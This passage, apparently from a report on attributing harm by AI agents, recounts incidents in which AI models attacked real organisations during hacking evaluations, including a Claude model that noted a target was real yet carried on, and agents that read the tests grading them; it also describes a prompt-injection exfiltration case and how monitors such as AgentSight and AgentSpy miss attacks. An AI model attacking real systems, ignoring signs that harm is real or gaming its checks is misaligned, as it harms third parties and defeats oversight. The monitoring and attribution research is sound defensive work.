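Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the intrusion, but not the warnings in May and June or the discovery on 19 and 20 July. The public knows about the warnings and the discovery mainly from OpenAI.

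### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and on 23 July Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By 24 July it had identified three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest from April.

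The models were taking hacking tests in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic with evaluations. Anthropic told them that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the internet was available. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company and gained access to a database. In another, Claude published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, it broke into a company's web application after failing to reach its intended target.

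The transcripts were misleading because they said the model was in a simulation, which gave readers little reason to worry about what looked like an attack on a made-up company. A prompt that mentions a simulation shows only what someone told the model, and in July Anthropic found that some of its own apparent tests had been real attacks. In February, it had suspected that many apparent thefts in its customers' traffic were tests.

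A model's beliefs about whether its environment is real aren't dependable either. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package, correctly reasoned early on that this would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. It then dismissed that possibility, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. An internal test model also began by treating its targets as simulated, but stopped after realising that one was real.

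In other transcripts, however, a careful reader could have found the problem. In all four runs involving the company that shared its name with the fictional target, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. Anthropic found all three incidents from its existing records within about a day of starting to look. It acknowledges that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

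A company can hardly read every run, so it has to search its transcripts and know what to search for. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic knew to check whether a model had reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed off. That search could easily have missed other kinds of harm that nobody had thought of yet.

| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
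|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tools | OpenAI, in its own research environment | Anthropic's evaluations used an environment that Irregular supplied |
| What the records contained | The agents' reasoning and actions, messages between agents, and security alerts | Transcripts with the models' reasoning and actions |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI separately noticed activity inside its own systems | Anthropic, since the two organisations it could reach had not noticed |
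| Delay before the company recognised the outside harm | Nine days, from 11 to 20 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest incident, from April to 24 July |
| Main failure | Staff saw warnings but didn't connect them or stop the runs in time | Nobody examined the transcripts in time, and the prompts described the environment wrongly |

A harmed organisation does not always notice the harm first. Hugging Face did, but at least two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case did not. The registry where Claude published its package removed it automatically after about an hour. This limited the damage, but Anthropic discovered Claude's role only when it reviewed the transcripts. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a provider's agents have done no harm.

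In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed files belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, and OpenAI learned of this in August. Any of the failures described here could have caused this delay of between one and three months. To identify the cause, an investigator would need to know what records OpenAI had stored in June, whether they showed that the files were real, and when someone first looked at the records.

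### What laboratory incidents can't measure

Incidents in the companies' own test runs don't measure how often customers' agents cause harm. The three incidents in Anthropic's review involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But these were runs in which someone had instructed a model to break into a computer, without the usual safeguards against misuse, so the rate doesn't apply to an agent like the shop's, which answers questions about parcels.

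Customers' agents could well cause this kind of harm less often. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the harness and instructions it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened in its evaluations. But both companies are assessing their own safeguards against attacks they already knew about.

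Customers may also cause harm that the laboratory runs wouldn't predict. GTG-1002 used a released product and got around the model's safety training by lying about who they were, while no customer in the 2026 evaluations was trying to deceive the provider. When harm does occur, the provider may have much less to examine. Anthropic had full transcripts of its evaluations, but for an API customer it may have only isolated calls, or nothing.

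No correction can turn the figure of one in 23,500 into a rate for customers. Dividing it by OpenAI's factor of a hundred would give about one in 2.4 million, but that would combine two companies' models on different tests and would still describe agents told to hack. Calculating a rate for customers would require counts of their runs and of the harms those runs caused. Anthropic's study of 998,481 calls provides neither, because it couldn't group the calls into runs or establish which had taken effect.

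## Evidence from customers, affected services and operating systems

Other parties can often tell whether a tool call took effect when the provider can't. The customer's computers may have recorded what a command did, and the service that the agent changed usually keeps its own log. An investigator can confirm that a call took effect by matching these records with the provider's.

Suppose the shop keeps its files in a shared folder on a hosting company's file server, and an agent on the shop's own server frees up space in that folder every week. One afternoon the model proposes `./cleanup.sh photos`, and the harness returns "done". The next morning, the file `contracts.zip` is missing from the photo folder. The provider has only the command and the output, and the file's name appears in neither.

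### Joining the records of one deletion

The investigator obtains three more records, simplified here:

```text
14:02:09.10  harness log       call toolu_B7: started process 5120, ./cleanup.sh photos
14:02:09.31  operating system  process 5121 (child of 5120): unlink /shared/photos/contracts.zip, success
14:02:09.34  hosting company   client shop-server: deleted photos/contracts.zip
```

The second line records a system call, a request from a program to the operating system. On Linux, the `unlink` call deletes a file.

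The call ID `toolu_B7` connects the provider's transcript to the harness log. The process number connects the harness log to the operating system's record, and the file's path connects that record to the hosting company's log. Matching these records doesn't require perfectly synchronised clocks, because a file can be removed from a folder only once unless someone puts it back.

Without the operating system's record, the investigator would know only that the script started just before the file was deleted from the shop's server. An employee working on the same server could have deleted it.

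If the shop also traces its agent, the trace may help. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for traces that lets programs pass a shared ID to each other. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *AgentSight* that an OpenTelemetry working group is developing common standards for AI applications. If the script and the file server both recorded the trace's ID, the investigator could follow the trace to the deletion. But a simple cleanup script probably wouldn't pass the ID on, so the trace would end at the command.

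| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's transcript | The model proposed the command, and the harness reported "done" | Whether the script ran | The provider |
| Harness log | The harness recorded starting the script | Which files the script deleted | The shop, or the agent if it can write to the log |
| OpenTelemetry trace | The order and duration of the steps that the software recorded | Anything the script did without recording it | The shop before sending it, and whoever stores it |
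| Operating system's record | A program that the script started deleted `contracts.zip` | Why the script included this file | An administrator at the shop |
| Hosting company's log | The file server deleted the file at the request of the shop's server | Which person or program at the shop sent the request | The hosting company |

The harness and the operating system are separate programs, so a bug in one is unlikely to cause a matching error in the other. Agreement between their records is therefore good evidence against an innocent mistake. It is much weaker evidence against dishonesty by the shop, because one administrator there could edit both records. The hosting company's log is more useful for checking the shop's honesty, although the company might have its own reasons to mislead if a fault on its server had destroyed the file.

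Even all five records together don't prove that the contracts are lost, since the hosting company may have a backup.

### What a customer can collect about its own agents

Large firms can collect such records routinely. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a system that Uber runs on more than 7,200 computers. Once an hour, a small program reads the files where the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and Cline store their history. It reconstructs each session from the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning, and the tool calls and their results, then sends the reconstructed session to Uber's security systems. Uber processes more than 10,000 sessions a day this way.

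Li and colleagues built the system because ordinary security software records that a program wrote a file but not the prompt that led to it. Uber used the system to find hundreds of cases in which passwords or access keys had left its network.

The system's detector was less complete in testing. It caught 67% of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. The developers favoured precision because each false alarm starts an expensive investigation. A session without an alert is therefore only moderate evidence that nothing went wrong.

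Because the program runs hourly, it may find nothing to collect if an agent deletes its own history twenty minutes after a mistake. Sending each event to another machine as it happens would reduce this risk. The reconstructed session still relies on the coding agent's own files, so it may include the command `./cleanup.sh photos` but not the names of the deleted files.

### Recording what a script does

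To find out what a script did, someone has to record the operating system's activity while the script runs. AgentSight does this on Linux with eBPF, a feature that lets small, checked programs run inside the operating system's core. AgentSight also reads the messages between the agent and the model at the point where the computer encrypts or decrypts them.

AgentSight then uses three clues to match the model's responses with later activity:

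- **Process lineage:** it follows each program back to the program that started it.
- **Timing:** it looks for activity within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response.
- **Matching text:** it looks for file names, web addresses or commands from the response in later system calls.

In the shop's case, the text `./cleanup.sh photos` would connect the response to the script, and process lineage would connect the script to the deletion. If a manager had approved the command twenty minutes later, the timing would no longer help, but the text and process lineage might still be enough to connect the response to the deletion.

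Zheng and colleagues demonstrated AgentSight in three case studies. In the first, an agent was told to build a program, and the program's instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, from which a second language model identified the attack. In the other two studies, AgentSight detected an agent that kept repeating a failed search and six coding agents that were delaying one another. These cases show that the method can work, but the researchers report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

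*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent inside a small virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts. In one run, the agent's own log contained a single piece of code that looked up seven titles. AgentSpy recorded this code connecting to Crossref, a database of scholarly publications, 35 times.

The researchers first tested whether these records distinguish one kind of work from another. They ran 77 tasks three times each with three models, all using OpenAI's Codex harness. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task resembled each other more than the runs in a set that mixed different tasks did.

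They then examined the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. In 16 of these (18%), two researchers found activity unrelated to the task, such as contacting an irrelevant web service. In six, all with the same model, the agent had read the tests that would grade its work. None of this was visible from the final answers, which were correct.

For the security test, Bühler and colleagues took five attacks from an existing benchmark, each hidden in a script that came with the agent's instructions. They ran each task five times with an instruction to use the malicious script and five times without that instruction. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. AgentSpy flagged 14 of those 18 and raised no alarm in the other 32 runs.

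All four misses involved the same attack, which added an unauthorised destination to the settings of Git, a program for managing versions of code. AgentSpy's rules cover actions such as reading private keys, changing files outside the agent's work folder and contacting unapproved servers, but this change stayed inside the work folder and used no network. AgentSpy therefore detected four of five distinct attacks, and five is too few to predict how it would do against others. The deletion of `contracts.zip` might not trigger an alarm either, if the shop had made the photo folder part of the agent's work folder.

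Neither study measured the effect on speed very precisely. AgentSight slowed three tasks by 2.9% on average, but the researchers ran each task only three times with it and three times without. Bühler and colleagues used ten runs per condition and found no significant slowdown in any of 12 comparisons, but running times varied so much that they could have detected only a large one. They calculated that confirming the differences they observed would take between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition. If running times varied as much in the AgentSight study, its 2.9% figure is very unreliable.

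Both tools have to be in place before the incident. Rerunning the agent afterwards in AgentSpy's virtual machine might show what `cleanup.sh` usually deletes, but not what it deleted that afternoon. Neither tool can record what happens inside the hosting company's file server.

### Tracing an unknown agent to an account

In the cases so far, the investigator knew whose agent to examine. The victim of an agent often doesn't know this. Hugging Face, for example, had the attack traffic but could not identify OpenAI from it. Chocron and colleagues propose a way for an outside party and a provider to connect what each can observe.

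Suppose an unknown agent keeps requesting returns at the shop under invented names. The procedure could go like this:

1. The shop reports the problem to an authorised party, such as the police or the abuse team of the platform that hosts its support chat.
2. The authorised party puts a distinctive signal into the next reply. In the paper's example, this is a reference code in a support message, such as RMA-7T4Q19.
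3. The agent's harness passes the reply to its model, so the code reaches the provider. The authorised party notes that the agent received the message at 14:05:10.
4. The authorised party asks each participating provider to search its logs from 14:04:40 to 14:05:40 for the code.
5. A provider that finds the code identifies the session and the account. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or release the details through legal process.

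The provider searches its own logs, so the authorised party receives no unrelated conversations. The customer doesn't have to cooperate with the search or know about it.

How likely is it that the code leads to the wrong account? The expected number of false matches is the number of other sessions in the window times the chance that one of them matches:

$$\text{expected false matches} = N \times p$$

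Say that 50,000 other sessions are active in that minute, an invented figure. The code has six random characters after "RMA-", each a letter or a digit, so there are $36^6$, or about 2.2 billion, possibilities. Even if every other session contained a random code in the same format, the result would be

$$50{,}000 \times \frac{1}{36^6} \approx 0.00002$$

That is one false match in roughly 44,000 searches. A more likely error is that the search finds a session that did contain the code but whose owner didn't cause the harm. For example, the shop's own support agent has the same conversation in its context, so the search will also find the agent's session if it uses the same provider.

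Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had placed in a conversation and every code in the web server responses of a hacking test. Codes in web pages were harder to get to the model because many agents shorten a page first. Simple extraction programs kept nearly all of the eight best-placed visible codes. When a language model shortened the page instead, each of those eight survived more than 60% of the time.

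A voice agent might mishear a code such as RMA-7T4Q19, and a harness that summarises old messages might drop it. In these cases, the researchers use broader properties of the content, such as a caller's mood and manner of speaking. The authorised party secretly picks several properties from a long list and works them into what the agent reads. The provider then uses a classifier to find sessions that contain enough of the chosen properties.

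The table shows the results for five properties per session. A match required at least three of them in conversations and at least four in the other two settings. The last column applies the measured rates to the hypothetical 50,000 sessions.

| Type of agent | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions that matched by mistake | Expected false matches among 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 96.4% | 1.5% | 750 |
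| Web | 96.9% | 10.6% | 5,300 |
| Cyber | 96.4% | 3.6% | 1,800 |

A provider can hardly suspend 750 accounts to stop one. A stricter setting for conversations, which requires six of nine properties to match, reduced mistaken matches to 0.2% but found only 79% of the marked sessions. It would still match about 100 sessions by mistake.

Repeating the procedure would help more. If the authorised party marked three messages in the same conversation, each with fresh properties, and the errors were independent, the 750 false matches would fall to about 11 after the second message and to fewer than one after the third. The right session would have about a 90% chance of matching all three times. Real errors are probably not independent, since a chatty conversation may match many lists of properties, so I expect a smaller improvement.

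The tests used synthetic conversations, public web pages and a purpose-built hacking agent, not a provider's real logs. In the web and cyber tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. The cyber error rate comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. An operator who deliberately alters what the agent reads can lower the detection rates, sometimes sharply, though this often makes the agent perform worse.

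The method works only if the provider still has the session's inputs, which its retention rules may prevent. It can sometimes work after the agent has stopped, because any long text that is unique within the time window can serve as the signal. For example, if the shop sent the agent an unusual order number last Tuesday, an authorised party could ask providers to search for that number.

### Identifiers and activity logs since 2024

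It would be simpler if agents identified themselves, as Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024. They suggested, for example, that an agent's request to another company's service could include an identifier in its header. The identifier might show only that an agent sent the request, or it might specify which agent. An attached "agent card" could name the people responsible for the agent and list its permitted tools. The company running the service could then refuse a deletion request from an agent permitted only to read.

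The same paper proposed keeping activity logs both at the company that serves the agent and at the services the agent uses. According to the paper, the company's logs would probably reveal more about the agent's overall behaviour, and the services' logs more about a tool's effects. The deletion of `contracts.zip` fits this, since the provider has a record of the conversation and the hosting company has a record of the deletion.

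Logging is more advanced than identification. Ansari finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all connect model requests to an authenticated account and offer some form of request tracing. But this identifies the customer to the provider, not to the hosting company. The client name in an MCP request is little help either, because the client software supplies it. An honest customer's agent may well identify itself accurately, but a missing identifier doesn't show that a person was responsible.

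### Signed receipts

Several projects would have software sign a receipt for each tool call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the program that runs the tools also makes the receipts. For the cleanup command, the signed part of a receipt could look like this:

```text
id:           r-3051
tool_name:    "bash"
input_hash:   hash of "./cleanup.sh photos"
output_hash:  hash of "done"
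timestamp:    14:02:09
```

A hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing the text almost certainly changes the hash. The program computes the signature from these fields with a secret key that the model doesn't have, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a command it falsely claims to have run.

The receipt for `./cleanup.sh photos` would be genuine and unaltered, but it would contain nothing about `contracts.zip`. If the harness had made up the word "done", the signature would still be valid. A signature shows that someone with the key issued the record and that nobody without the key has changed it since, but not that the record is true or complete.

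This system signs receipts with HMAC, which uses the same key to create and check signatures. An investigator who wants to check the shop's receipts therefore needs a key that would also let them forge receipts. With a public-key signature, anyone can check a receipt, but only the holder of the private key can make one. The shop could still sign a false receipt in either case.

*Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) goes further and claims that an agent can't perform an undetected operation, because every valid tool call passes through the software that signs receipts. This holds only if the agent has no other way to act. In the shop's case, the signing software would record the start of the script but not its deletions, which would go directly to the operating system. The design also keeps receipts in a log where later changes can be detected, but this doesn't help detect an action that never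 produced a receipt.

A receipt's value as evidence depends on who holds the signing key. According to *Notarized Agents* (2026), in Agent Receipts, an open specification, the platform that runs the agent signs the receipts. Pipelock, a product, signs them with a separate program that the operator runs. Its developers had planned signing by an independent witness but had not released it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, also has a draft format for signed receipts, but anyone can submit a draft.

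*Notarized Agents* proposes that the service receiving a request issue the receipt. In the shop's case, the hosting company would sign a statement that it had deleted `contracts.zip` at the request of the shop's server. This would be the most useful receipt for the investigator, because the signer would have carried out the deletion and the shop couldn't forge the statement. It still wouldn't show which program at the shop had requested the deletion.

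*Actions with Receipts* (2026) reports separately whether a receipt is intact and whether the evidence supports the claim based on it. An investigator should do the same. The paper also warns that receipt logs can retain sensitive content, so a shop that keeps them for years would need to limit who can read them.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation uses hardware to provide evidence of what software is running. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that can produce a signed statement about the code inside it. If the shop ran its harness there, an outsider could check that it was the published version and not one altered to return false results. The harness could still receive false information from a program outside the environment.

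Ansari instead considers having the provider run the model in such an environment. This could prove which model proposed `./cleanup.sh photos`, but not what the script did on the shop's server. The hardware is available, but none of the four providers in the study offers this kind of proof through its model API.

### Readiness and an uncooperative customer

Ansari rates the 20 mechanisms in his taxonomy first by whether the technology exists and then by how well each withstands different adversaries. One of these adversaries is the "deployer", the firm that builds the model into a product or service. In most of the cases above, the deployer is the customer. The table shows the three mechanisms closest to the evidence in this section.

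| Mechanism | Readiness | Against a deployer with few resources | Against one with moderate resources | Against a state-level deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account identity and request tracing | Available now | Adequate | Less than adequate | Inadequate |
| Signing of tool calls and agent traces | Available now | Adequate | Adequate | Partial |
| Attested hardware for running the model | Two to three years away | Less than adequate | Adequate | Partial |

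Of the 20 mechanisms, nine are adequate against a deployer with few resources, two against one with moderate resources, and none against a state. The result for states partly reflects Ansari's assumption that a state can run models on its own hardware, where no provider could observe its agents. A customer who sends requests to a provider leaves at least an account and a series of requests with that provider.

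The rating for "Signing of tool calls" is based on signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to the model's reasoning and, in Google's case, to its proposed calls. These signatures help the provider check that a customer has returned this material unchanged. They don't prove that a tool ran or show what happened on the customer's server, and outsiders can't use them to verify where a call came from.

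Ansari assigned the ratings alone, using providers' documentation from May 2026. A second person then rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without. One of the two disagreements was over signing tool calls, which the second rater considered less ready.

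This check covered readiness but not the ratings against adversaries, which look less reliable. For example, attested hardware is rated adequate against a deployer with moderate resources but not against one with few, who should be easier to handle. The ratings generally fall as deployers gain resources, and that trend is more believable than any single rating.

The taxonomy also covers only what providers can offer and leaves out the logs of the services that agents change. If the shop refuses to cooperate, the investigator should probably start with the hosting company, which has its own record of the deletion.
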